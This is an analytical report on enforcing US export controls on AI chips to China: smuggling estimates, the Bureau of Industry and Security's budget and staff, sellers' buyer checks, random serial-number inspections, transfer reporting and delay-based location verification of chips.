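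Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* judged smuggling unlikely to provide the millions of chips that Chinese companies would need to fill this gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100e, which Epoch AI puts at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That implies Colossus 2 has about 1.2 million H100e, nearly twice Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China through 2025.

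Chinese developers also seem short of chips. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. In DePue's test, the newest readable models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper, the Nvidia chip generation before Blackwell. Saif Khan, a former White House official, told Reuters that reliance on smuggled Blackwells shows how few AI chips China can make itself.

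It is hard to tell from the performance of Chinese models how much smuggled chips help or how much export controls slow China down, because nobody knows how far behind the models would be without smuggling, or without controls. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had lagged the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 came out later, so the gap may have changed.

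Models trained on Chinese chips give a rough idea of how much smuggled chips add. The delivery and services company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham finds this technically plausible, but independent benchmarks place LongCat below the leading models. He also estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 27,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips for 90 days, roughly ten times the number of Blackwells in DePue's estimate.

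The controls therefore still seem to limit how much AI China can develop and run, but smuggling and renting have made them much less effective at keeping a few leading developers from training competitive models. The balance between smuggling and renting could change after the November 2026 rule on remote access. Tang and Tran warned in February that tighter cloud rules could push Chinese companies towards smuggled hardware. Replacing just a tenth of the remote access in Zakaria's estimate would require smuggling another 100,000 H100e, about as much as Grunewald and Fist's model implies for all of 2024.

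## Who enforces the controls, and with what staff, money and legal powers?

The November 2026 rule gives the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) more to police, and it already had more cases than its investigators could handle. *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up* (Timura and Toussaint, 2026) describes BIS as a 500-person agency that controls exports of everything from commercial aircraft to semiconductors. Its agents also investigate illegal exports to Russia and Iran, so its budget and staff numbers cover far more than AI chips.

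### Who does what

BIS has two main parts. Export Administration writes the rules and decides on licence applications. Export Enforcement employs special agents, who investigate violations, and analysts, who identify suspicious foreign companies. BIS can fine a company or take away its right to export, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges. The department's Counterintelligence and Export Control Section supervises these cases.

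The FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the main investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, have their own agents working on illegal exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) places some agents in FBI offices in 14 cities and in HSI offices in Baltimore and Detroit. The Commerce and Justice Departments also run a joint Disruptive Technology Strike Force. It had brought 26 criminal cases by the end of 2024, according to BIS's *Export Enforcement Releases 2024 Year in Review*, but these covered all kinds of sensitive technology going to China, Russia and Iran.

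Intelligence agencies play a limited part in enforcement. Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025 that the agencies worked with BIS through its Information Triage Unit, which mainly helps BIS judge licence applications. This was of little use against chip smugglers, who do not apply for licences. The unit could become more useful now that many sales to Malaysia and four other countries need a licence, since it may see the names of some front companies before the chips ship. Grunewald and Fist wanted a joint team to map smuggling networks and warn BIS of shipments about to leave.

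The Supermicro case shows how long enforcement can take. Charges came about ten months after the alleged shipments of spring 2025, and the first sentencing is due in September 2027, more than two years after the servers left.

### The budget

The various figures cited for BIS's enforcement budget measure different things. Each US fiscal year starts in October of the previous calendar year.

| Fiscal year | All of BIS | Enforcement | Enforcement positions |
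|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, granted | $191 million | $86 million | 247 |
| 2025, granted | $191 million | $87 million | No figure |
| 2026, requested | $303 million | $192 million | 473 |
| 2026, granted | $235 million | $122 million | 299 |
| 2027, requested | $450 million | $301 million | 669 |

The figures for 2024 and the 2026 request come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025). It also shows that a lower figure for 2024, about $55 million, covers only the part of the enforcement budget that officials classify as defence-related.

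The $122 million sometimes given as the 2025 enforcement budget is for fiscal 2026, according to the primary source, testimony by BIS's head, Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*. By coincidence, the Trump administration first proposed increasing the 2026 budget for BIS as a whole by $122 million, as the Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America's Technological Edge* reported. That increase would have raised the budget from $191 million to $313 million, the figure Grunewald and Fist cite as the request. The formal request was $303 million.

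A House bill included the full $303 million that BIS requested (Axios, 2025), while a Senate committee approved $211 million (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*, 2025). Congress settled on $235 million (Torres, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*, 2026), which gave BIS $44 million of the $112 million increase it had asked for. Most of the increase went to enforcement, whose budget rose by about $35 million.

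The House Appropriations Committee has again backed the full request for 2027. It approved the spending bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to its *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026). The bill contains $450 million for BIS, according to the committee Democrats' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies*, but the previous year's result is a good reason not to count on that money. The bill would also give the FBI $11.4 billion for salaries and expenses, more than 90 times BIS's 2026 enforcement budget.

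*Export Controls* (2025), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, found that BIS's funding had already risen by 52% after inflation between 2013 and 2024. But more than half of the new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains, such as software in Chinese cars. Enforcement grew from 171 to 247 positions over the same period, while licensing went from 217 to 218.

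### Agents, officers and departures

In mid-2025 BIS had about 150 criminal investigators, with an average of 23 cases each. FBI and HSI agents who do similar work typically have 6 to 10. BIS said that 193 more investigators would bring its average into that range. That is roughly right, since 3,450 cases divided among 343 investigators is about 10 each. But enforcement got only 52 more positions for 2026. Even if all of them went to investigators, the average would still be about 17 cases.

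For 2027 the Commerce Department has asked for 290 more agents and 23 support staff at a cost of nearly $152 million, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler's figures imply a larger increase of 370 positions and $179 million, possibly because they include the officials BIS wants to send abroad. He told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", but his request would little more than double it.

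Few of these people work where the chips go missing. In June 2025 BIS had 12 export control officers checking shipments abroad, based in ten cities. Six covered all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and one of those six reportedly covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Kessler wants to increase the number of enforcement officials overseas from 25 to 65, though the 25 may include posts that BIS has funded but not yet filled.

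According to Grunewald and Fist, BIS reportedly had only two Mandarin speakers on staff as of May 2024. Chinese law and an agreement between the US and Chinese governments also reportedly limit what BIS can investigate in China. Investigators therefore have to catch most shipments before they reach China, in countries where BIS has very few people.

Money alone may not fill BIS's staffing gaps quickly. GAO found that 52 of the agency's 585 positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024 and that it had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016. BIS could not tell the auditors whether anyone had used the 2016 plan after 2017, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

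Many more people have left since. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports staff turnover of nearly 20% at BIS. Turnover includes people who were replaced, so BIS may have shrunk by less. A July 2026 letter from Elizabeth Warren, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), gives a similar figure, but for the whole Commerce Department. Warren asked how many people had left BIS since January 2025.

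Licensing has also played a larger part in policing smuggling since November 2026, because BIS now has to judge applications for five more countries. The average application took 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023, according to Warren's letter. Faster processing would help honest buyers, but BIS needs time and technical staff to find out whether a new data centre company in Johor is a front.

### What sellers are liable for

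To convict an exporter, prosecutors must show that it broke the rules "willfully", which broadly means that it knew it was doing something illegal. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets a lower bar for civil fines. Grunewald and Fist note that BIS can fine a company without proving that it knew of a violation. Negligence and concealment still affect how BIS treats a case.

What a seller knew still matters a lot in practice, because the rule often depends on it. Before November 2026, a seller often broke no rule if it did not know that its H100s were going on from Malaysia to China. Grunewald and Fist add that BIS is reportedly reluctant to use its power to fine companies that broke the rules unknowingly.

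Sellers therefore have little reason to find out where their chips end up. If a server maker asks a distributor for its customers' names and gets a suspicious answer, it must give up the sale or risk knowingly violating the controls. Running only the usual checks on the distributor lets it keep the sale and later say that it was deceived. The legal definition of knowledge covers deliberate ignorance, but that is hard to prove against a company that made some checks and stopped. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations if they fail to investigate warning signs properly.

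The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement* reports that the maximum fine is twice the value of the transaction or about $374,000 per violation, and that BIS's enforcement chief considers this too low. But a reseller that earns 10% on a sale would lose money on average if it had more than a 5% chance of being fined twice the sale's value. For a company that earns 50%, the chance would have to be above 25%. Higher fines would therefore help most with very profitable companies. For ordinary resellers, the larger problem is that BIS seldom catches a seller on whom it can impose the maximum.

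### Do fines pay for enforcement?

Grunewald and Fist argue that a larger BIS budget would probably pay for itself through fines. CNAS puts the break-even point at maximum fines on about 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, which is 1.5% of its median estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS seems to have divided the proposed $122 million budget increase by twice the price of an H100, taking that price to be about $29,000. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made the same argument to a House subcommittee in April 2026, saying that new agents would bring in "way, way more revenue" than they cost, according to Roll Call.

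The claim fits the results for fiscal 2025 but not those for fiscal 2024. The Commerce Department (2026) told Congress that enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal 2025 and produced $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, which together are more than three times the cost. For fiscal 2024, BIS's budget papers show about $11.5 million in fines, nearly $3 million in forfeitures and just over $15 million in restitution. The total was about a third of the enforcement budget, and half of it was restitution, which normally goes to victims rather than the government.

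A few large cases can explain the jump in fines between these two years; extra money cannot, since the budget barely changed. BIS fined Cadence, a maker of chip design software, $95 million in July 2025, equal to about half of all the penalties of that fiscal year. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million settlement with Applied Materials, which makes chip manufacturing equipment. The only larger penalty that BIS has imposed without a parallel case by another agency was probably the $300 million that Seagate agreed to pay in 2023. BIS says that its agents have brought in an average of more than $3.3 million each per year since 2012, but in fiscal 2024 the fines came to less than $80,000 per agent.

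The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) prefers to report penalties by calendar year. Its *Annual Report to Congress* puts penalties in 2025 at about $324 million, and Kessler gives $16 million for 2024. In July 2026 he said that administrative penalties so far that year were already double the 2025 level. None of the three large settlements he named was for smuggling AI chips. In one of them, Bosch paid $36 million over microelectronics and automotive software.

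All three companies have assets the US government can reach and businesses they want to protect, while a shell company in Malaysia has neither. Maximum fines on 2,100 H100s would cover the proposed increase only if BIS could collect them, and most of the companies that could pay are suppliers that say they were deceived. If BIS could hold Supermicro responsible for all $510 million of servers in its case, the maximum fine would be more than $1 billion, enough to pay for the requested 2027 increase in enforcement for over five years. If it cannot, it may collect very little from the largest known scheme.

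A bigger enforcement budget could therefore pay for itself over several years, but the money would probably come mostly from cases like Applied Materials rather than from chip smugglers. Whether enforcement pays for itself is also an odd test of success, because enforcement that deterred smuggling would bring in less money. Even $300 million a year is small compared with the billions of dollars' worth of servers that prosecutors believe one scheme moved.

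### Did Commerce hold back its own investigators?

Some former officials say that staffing was not the main obstacle in 2025. One told CBS News that "cases died inside Commerce." Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China nearly stopped that year, according to the excerpt in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). The investigators blamed interference by Lutnick and others. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported on 3 December that Commerce Department investigators had turned to the FBI as their cases stalled.

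The allegations are serious, but they come from insiders, at least some of whom have left the department. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) had reported similar complaints in November. Kessler gave the opposite impression when he testified in July about record penalties and agents who had helped bring the Supermicro charges. Both accounts could be partly true, because the large penalties were for other goods and one successful chip case does not rule out dozens of stalled ones. If the former officials are right, more agents would not have saved those investigations. Lutnick is due to testify about Nvidia on 17 December 2026.

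BIS has also made less use of one of its cheaper tools, the Entity List, which names foreign companies that need a licence to receive US goods. It added 465 entries in 2023 but none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026, according to Warren's letter. Elsewhere in the letter, Warren writes that there were four additions in 2026, but she probably meant the four regulatory notices that BIS had issued. She cites a Reuters report that the government held off listing more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, that officials considered security risks. Smugglers can replace a listed front company with a new one, so the list only works if BIS updates it often.

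CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) reports that government training and outreach for exporters have slowed while penalties have risen. This is a poor combination for stopping smuggling because BIS depends on sellers to recognise suspicious buyers.

### What Commerce told Nvidia about Megaspeed

The dispute over Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company whose chips investigators are trying to trace, is partly about whether Nvidia got a warning. BIS can send a supplier an "is informed" letter, which formally tells it that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer, so the supplier can no longer say it did not know. Nvidia told the Financial Times that Megaspeed was neither the subject of such a letter nor on the Entity List when Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Gioino (2026), *Jensen Huang admits some Nvidia chips ended up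 in China*.

If the Commerce Department suspected Megaspeed from 2024 and never sent a letter, Nvidia has a better defence and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has more to explain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has already blamed Lutnick for not blacklisting Megaspeed sooner. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know why the administration did not tell Nvidia about its concerns.

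On 1 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro. He also asked for a list of all "is informed" letters sent since 1 January 2025. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, so the list would omit any letter sent that year, although Nvidia's statement suggests there was none.

The lack of a letter would not settle what Nvidia knew. Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, which was a strong hint, and Nvidia blocked the company the next month. It is harder to establish what Nvidia knew or could have found out before then. According to Gioino, the Republican majority on the House Foreign Affairs Committee says Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed, how many chips it had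 sold to the company or why it had stopped. A chief executive may not handle such details, but the law also gives a company little reason to make sure he hears about them.

### Enforcement in Singapore, Malaysia and Taiwan

BIS officers cannot arrest people in other countries, so much of the enforcement in Asia depends on local police and customs officers, who apply their own countries' laws. The forgery charges in Taiwan and the fraud charges in Singapore are for deception rather than for smuggling itself.

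Malaysia has gone further towards an export control of its own. The permit it introduced in 2025 gives its customs officers a legal reason to stop AI chips at the border without waiting for the US government. But officers can only use permits to identify chips that someone declares, so they still have to open boxes or get a tip to find undeclared shipments, such as the servers at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026.

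All three governments have reason to be careful because servers are a large and mostly legal business for them. The US licence requirement of November 2026 gives Malaysia and Singapore a stronger commercial interest in stopping smuggling.

The US government has sometimes made enforcement harder. BIS's budget papers describe Singapore and Malaysia as partners in preventing diversion, but Singapore's requests for help with Megaspeed achieved little. More export control officers in Asia would not have solved that problem, because the supplier's records were in the United States.

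## What can sellers' checks, inspections and reporting rules catch?

Singapore's police needed Supermicro's records because sellers, rather than governments, do most of the checking before an AI server ships. BIS relies on exporters to screen their buyers and inspects only a small number of shipments itself. Most of these checks compare a buyer with its own paperwork, so they can stop a careless smuggler, but a front company that has prepared good paperwork can pass them.

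### What sellers check

A careful seller first confirms that the buyer exists and checks the names of the buyer and its owners against government lists such as the Entity List. It then asks for an end-user certificate, a signed statement of who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. For some large orders, it also visits the buyer's site. The seller also looks for warning signs, known as red flags. CSIS's examples include a steel mill that orders advanced chips and a buyer who turns down installation and training. In May 2025 BIS published guidance with red flags specific to data centres and companies that rent out computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*.

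Identity checks are weak because front companies are legally registered. Grunewald and Fist write that anyone can set up a shell company online within days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. To look established, smugglers can also use a "shelf company", registered long ago and left dormant. CSIS adds that a front may do some honest business and produce accounts good enough to satisfy the screening software that large sellers use.

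List screening catches only companies already on a government list, and Megaspeed was not on the Entity List when Nvidia stopped selling to it. An end-user certificate stops only people who are unwilling to sign a false one. It is more useful afterwards as evidence of a lie, and Singapore's fraud charges are based on false statements of this kind. Red flags help sellers spot buyers whose orders make no sense, but a cloud company has an obvious reason to order thousands of chips, so a front company posing as one may not raise any.

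A site visit shows where the chips are on that day. In the case of the 2,400 H100s reported by The Information, a broker gave the Malaysian shell company a website and an email address, and rented data centre space to hold the chips in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. Video inspections are cheaper than visits, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) warns that they are easier to stage, for instance with AI-generated footage. The guide, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, recommends software that searches company filings for hidden owners. The software can screen buyers before a sale but cannot monitor them afterwards.

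Sellers rarely announce that they have turned away a suspicious buyer, so it is hard to tell how often their checks succeed. The public cases are therefore mostly failures or late successes, such as Nvidia's decision to cut off Megaspeed.

### Beyond the first buyer

Sellers usually check the company that pays them, not that company's customers. They have no contract with later buyers, and a distributor may not want to name its customers to a supplier that could sell to them directly. The legal rules on sellers' knowledge also give them little reason to ask who the later buyers are. According to CSIS, small resellers further down the chain often can't afford screening software and lack the experience to spot a well-disguised front company.

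The US chip industry's trade association says its members forbid customers to resell chips, ask riskier buyers for stronger certificates and regularly audit distributors' sales data, according to EMSNow's *The Critical Effort to Combat Illicit Chip Diversion*. But a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee staff report, *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), said that none of four chip companies audited all its distributors for export controls every year. The four included Nvidia's rival AMD but not Nvidia.

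Grunewald and Fist expect most smuggling to happen after a distributor has sold the chips, when these measures have the least effect. They want Nvidia to require strict checks from every company in its distribution network and refuse to supply any company that does not carry them out. BIS would periodically verify that the checks took place.

Even the licensed trade relies on buyers to screen their own customers. The H200 rule of January 2026 requires the Chinese purchaser to have procedures for doing this, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*.

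### How BIS inspects shipments

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out two kinds of end-use check. A pre-licence check, done before shipment, tests whether the buyer is genuine. A post-shipment verification tests whether the goods arrived and whether the buyer is using them as declared. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, only 54 of them before shipment. These figures cover all controlled goods, not just chips. The dozen export control officers abroad did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 135 each.

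The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) describes how the bureau (BIS) carries out a check. A specialist searches shipping records for risky transactions and tells the foreign government, the company or both to expect a visit. After the visit, BIS rates the check as favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of a violation) or unverified (the officer could not complete it). An unfavourable result should lead to an investigation.

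A US officer has no right to enter a foreign warehouse, so a check needs the company's cooperation and usually the host government's. But BIS can punish a refusal. According to Diaz Trade Law, a company that BIS cannot check may go on the Unverified List, which makes it harder for the company to buy American goods. Since October 2022, if the host government still blocks the check 60 days later, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. These penalties matter much less to a shell company that already has its chips than to a business that wants more American goods. CNAS suggested in 2023 that countries such as Malaysia and Singapore run their own checks with training from BIS, which would avoid the need to get their consent for US officers to do so.

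BIS selected 62 exports to China and Hong Kong for post-shipment checks in fiscal 2022, 238 in 2023 and 174 in 2024, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The increase followed the 60-day rule and may be a result of it. The 2024 figure is about one in every 10,000 exports, although the export total appears to include ordinary goods that don't need inspection.

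Of the 642 such checks that BIS selected between 2020 and 2024, 99 were still open when the auditors looked, and officers had never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned this from the auditors, because their computer system does not alert anyone to overdue checks.

More checks in China would do little against smuggling, because officers visit the buyer named in the export records, and for smuggled chips that is a company in Malaysia or somewhere else outside China. Inspectors in China can check whether licensed H200s are still with the approved buyer. But because of the legal limits on BIS's work in China, inspectors mostly have to discover smuggling by finding that chips are missing from the recorded buyers in other countries.

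BIS also chooses its targets haphazardly. A senior official compared the search to "finding a needle in a haystack". Most of the specialists interviewed for the Russia audit did not know of or use BIS's guidelines. One looked at transactions from the previous 12 months, while another looked at transactions up to five years old.

Because specialists look for suspicious shipments, their results are also weak evidence of how common diversion is. About 20% of the 676 Russia-related checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 ended as unfavourable or unverified, but that does not mean 20% of all such exports were diverted.

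### Random checks

In *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* (July 2023), Schneider, Fist and Heim proposed inspecting randomly chosen chips instead. Sellers would register each controlled chip with BIS by its unique number and report any that they later resold, lost or destroyed. Inspectors would then pick numbers from the register and ask the owners to show them those chips.

A small sample can reveal a large gap. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips but has sent 1,000 of them, or 10%, to China. If an inspector picks one serial number at random, there is a 90% chance that the chip is there. The chance that two chosen chips are both there is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. For 22 chips it is 0.9 multiplied by itself 22 times, which is about 10%. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is therefore:

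1 − 0.9^22 ≈ 0.90

The size of the data centre hardly matters, so 22 checks would work about as well for 100,000 chips. The size of the gap matters a great deal. If only 1% of the chips are gone, 22 checks find a gap just 20% of the time, and an inspector needs about 230 for a 90% chance. The general formula, where *m* is the missing share and *p* is the desired probability of finding a gap, is:

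number of checks = ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *m*)

If 50,000 of Megaspeed's 136,000 chips were missing, an inspector who checked ten at random would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one missing. But the inspector would need a full list of serial numbers and permission to open any box.

CNAS used the same formula for the world's exported chips. If 10,000 of a million registered chips were missing, 229 checks would have a 90% chance of detecting the loss. Doing this every six months means checking about one chip in 2,000 each year. A more recent proposal, IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, would have private auditors do the checks.

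| Proposal | Checks a year | Aim | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider and colleagues | 5,000 | More than 90% confidence that nobody is smuggling thousands of chips | Under $5 million |
| CNAS | 500 for a million chips, 5,000 for ten million | 90% chance of noticing 10,000 missing chips within six months | $10.9 million, rising to $11.8 million |
| IAPS | 840 per million chips | 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months | $2.5 million per million chips |

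The cost of the CNAS plan barely rises with the number of checks because most of the money would pay for 33 staff. Each check would cost only about $200, since owners would mail the chosen chips to a nearby US government office. The IAPS figures work out at about $3,000 a check, which suggests that inspectors would visit whole sites. For ten million chips, the IAPS plan would cost about $25 million a year, only about a fifth of BIS's 2026 enforcement budget.

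### What the sum assumes

The calculation assumes that the inspector draws at random from a complete list. BIS has no such list, and chips that never entered the register cannot be drawn. If the owner can choose which racks the inspector sees, 22 successful checks prove nothing about the other chips.

The inspector also has to give very short notice. If 10% of a data centre's chips are missing, a random sample of 22 will typically include two or three of the missing ones. With a week's warning, the owner could fly those few back from China. CNAS's mail-in plan relies on a deadline so short that only chips already in the country could arrive in time. The deadline is weak protection because chips are easy to move. CSIS calculates that 609 H100s would fit in one small freight box. Unannounced visits would work better, but BIS normally gives notice.

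Finally, inspectors must be honest and hard to fool. The dummy servers in the Supermicro case allegedly carried real serial-number stickers, so an inspector who read only the stickers would have found nothing missing. If 10% of the chips have been replaced with fakes and an inspector recognises only half of the fakes, the chance that 22 checks will find one falls from 90% to about 68% (1 − 0.95^22). CNAS's plan includes a plug-in scanner that reads the chip's identity, which should expose a non-working copy. Bribery is harder to rule out, particularly if local officials do the checks. CSIS puts the average pay of a Malaysian customs inspector at about $9,300 a year, less than half the price of one H100.

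If these conditions held, random checks could also measure smuggling. Suppose the register contained ten million chips and 466,000 of them, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 and 2025, were in China. Checking a random sample of 2,000 chips would take only slightly more checks than BIS completed for all goods in fiscal 2025. The sample would typically include about 93 missing chips, which would put the total between roughly 390,000 and 540,000 with 90% confidence, a much narrower range than Epoch AI's 211,000 to 1,086,000. But a new register would miss chips that smugglers had already moved, so it would measure future smuggling better than past smuggling.

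### Reporting transfers

In 2025, Grunewald and Fist proposed a simple way to collect the data for such a register. An owner that moved or sold more than 100 controlled items within three months would have to report this to BIS by the end of the following month if the transfer involved a foreign company or location. The report would be a spreadsheet with each item's serial number, its new owner and address, and the dates of the transfer. Grunewald and Fist modelled the proposal on an existing rule for thermal imaging cameras.

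The server maker would usually file an honest report, even though a smuggler would not. BIS would then know the serial numbers of the servers that should be in a certain building in Johor, and could send an inspector. A buyer that secretly shipped the servers on would have to lie to BIS or break the rules by not reporting. If one of the servers later turned up in China, BIS could trace it to its last reported owner.

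Smugglers could avoid reporting by staying under the threshold. The draft counts items in export category 4A090, which covers computers and assemblies containing AI chips. If an eight-chip server counts as one item, a company could move 100 servers, worth about $24 million, every three months without telling BIS. Counting individual chips would be stricter, but it would still miss most of the one-server shipments that C4ADS found. A larger smuggler could also divide its purchases among several shell companies.

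Grunewald and Fist think BIS could introduce the requirement with its existing budget and powers. Its powers are probably sufficient, but its budget is more doubtful. According to the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, BIS specialists already search millions of shipping records by hand, and their case system cannot merge data from different sources. BIS would need better software to use thousands of emailed spreadsheets.

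### Tracking deliveries

In 2024, CSIS proposed controls on who sells and transports the chips. Distributors and resellers would have to attend a workshop, pass a test and renew their certificates at least once a year. Buyers would have to choose a preapproved carrier at the time of sale. Each shipment would travel with a digital waybill, a tamper-resistant delivery record with a unique code that customs officers could scan and sign. Every month, carriers would tell BIS about any shipment that had not arrived within two to four weeks.

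In return, the plan would give sellers a share of the fee for each waybill and give carriers that agreed to BIS audits faster customs treatment. The plan needs workshops, analytics software and a regional unit with two to four BIS staff. CSIS describes the costs as modest but gives no total.

These measures would help against smugglers who divert goods on the way to the declared buyer. But in the Supermicro scheme, the servers reached Company-1 as declared, so the waybill would have recorded a successful delivery. Requiring a new waybill for every re-export would help only if customs officers recognised the goods despite false labels. CSIS concedes that determined smugglers would forge waybills and that shell companies would still pass identity checks. It aims to make smuggling harder and more expensive, not to stop it completely.

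### Burden and lost sales

The extra work looks small for large companies. Grunewald and Fist expect big sellers to automate their transfer reports, since they probably track most of the information already, and small ones to file by hand. IAPS estimates that its audits would cost about 0.005% of the price of the chips. CNAS, which also considered disruption to data centres, estimates that about 100 in every 2,000 chips fail each year and that its random checks would remove only one more. Even with Nvidia's most favourable reliability figure, 13 of the 2,000 would fail.

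Sellers may worry that checks will drive customers to competitors that ask fewer questions. Grunewald and Fist reply that demand is strong enough for Nvidia to sell to trustworthy American buyers instead. That works for Nvidia, but a reseller in Malaysia cannot easily find customers in the United States. Requiring checks from every seller would be fairer than leaving them voluntary, because nobody could win business by skipping them.

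CSIS raises privacy as another objection to a chip register. Intel put a unique serial number in its Pentium III processor in 1999, and the public reaction was so hostile that the company released a tool to disable the number and left it out of later models. The comparison is not very close, because Intel sold the Pentium III for home computers, whereas most AI chips are in company data centres. A register would also record where a chip is, not what its owner does with it.

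Companies can also lose sales if the government responds to weak checks with broader restrictions. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* argues that poor oversight leaves BIS little alternative to restricting exports to dozens of countries. The November 2026 licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries was a step towards such restrictions. The paper proposes lighter rules for chips with built-in security features that make them easier to monitor, which would give chip makers a commercial reason to add those features.

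## Can a chip prove where it is?

Software could check where a chip is much more often than inspectors can visit. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) proposes that servers in known places send timed messages to AI chips. The time a chip took to reply would show the farthest it could be from the server.

In 2024, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* still listed how to verify the location of AI hardware as an unanswered research question. As of December 2026, Nvidia requires some foreign customers to run software that partly works this way. But there appears to be no published test of the method against smugglers trying to beat it.

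### From reply time to distance

Researchers call the servers landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number it has never used before. The chip signs the number with a secret key, a calculation that only a holder of the key can do, and sends back the result. The landmark checks that the signature came from that particular chip and measures, on its own clock, how long the reply took.

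Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum. Because the signal has to travel both ways, a reply that takes *t* milliseconds means that:

distance to the chip ≤ 100 × *t* km

The chip is usually much closer than this limit because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to a website in New York travelled 11,050 km through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500 km.

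One reply therefore shows only that the chip is somewhere within a circle around the landmark. Several landmarks can narrow the location to the area where their circles overlap, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes. For export controls, one landmark is enough if its circle does not reach China.

### How close the landmark must be

If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore in 5 ms, it must be within 500 km of the landmark, an area that includes Singapore and much of peninsular Malaysia. Hainan, the nearest part of mainland China, is about 2,000 km away, so the chip can't be in mainland China. The reply does not show whether the chip is in Singapore or across the border in Johor, but that matters less for enforcing the controls on China.

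A chip in Hanoi is much harder to clear because the city is only about 150 km from the Chinese border. Even a landmark in Hanoi would have to receive the chip's reply within 1.5 ms. If the chip took 1 ms to sign the challenge, only 0.5 ms would be left for the signal to travel both ways. A landmark in Ho Chi Minh City could never clear the chip, however fast the network, because it is about 1,140 km from Hanoi but less than 900 km from Hainan. Any circle around it that includes Hanoi also includes part of China.

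The table shows the longest reply time that still rules out China when the landmark is in the same city as the chip.

| City | Distance to mainland China, including Hainan | Longest useful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | About 2,000 km | 20 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | About 1,900 km | 19 ms |
| Bangkok | About 830 km | 8 ms |
| Hanoi | About 150 km | 1.5 ms |

The method therefore suits most of the places that worry BIS, since none of the five countries in its November 2026 licence requirement borders China. It is less suited to Vietnam and India, which do border China and both appeared in the small shipments that C4ADS traced.

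Brass and Aarne tested the idea on network measurements between data centres. Messages between Tokyo and Osaka took an average of 4.665 ms each way, or 9.33 ms for the round trip, so a landmark in Osaka would show that a chip in Tokyo was within 933 km of it. They concluded that such a chip was not plausibly in China. This is correct by a small margin, because the nearest corner of China, by the borders with Russia and North Korea, is about 960 km from Osaka. A chip in Shanghai would take about 48.5 ms to reply, which would only show that it was within 4,848 km of Osaka. Both Shanghai and Tokyo are within that distance, so the owner could not prove that the chip was in Japan.

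Slow connections can make the result useless, because a reply that takes more than about 200 ms could have come from anywhere on Earth. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away.

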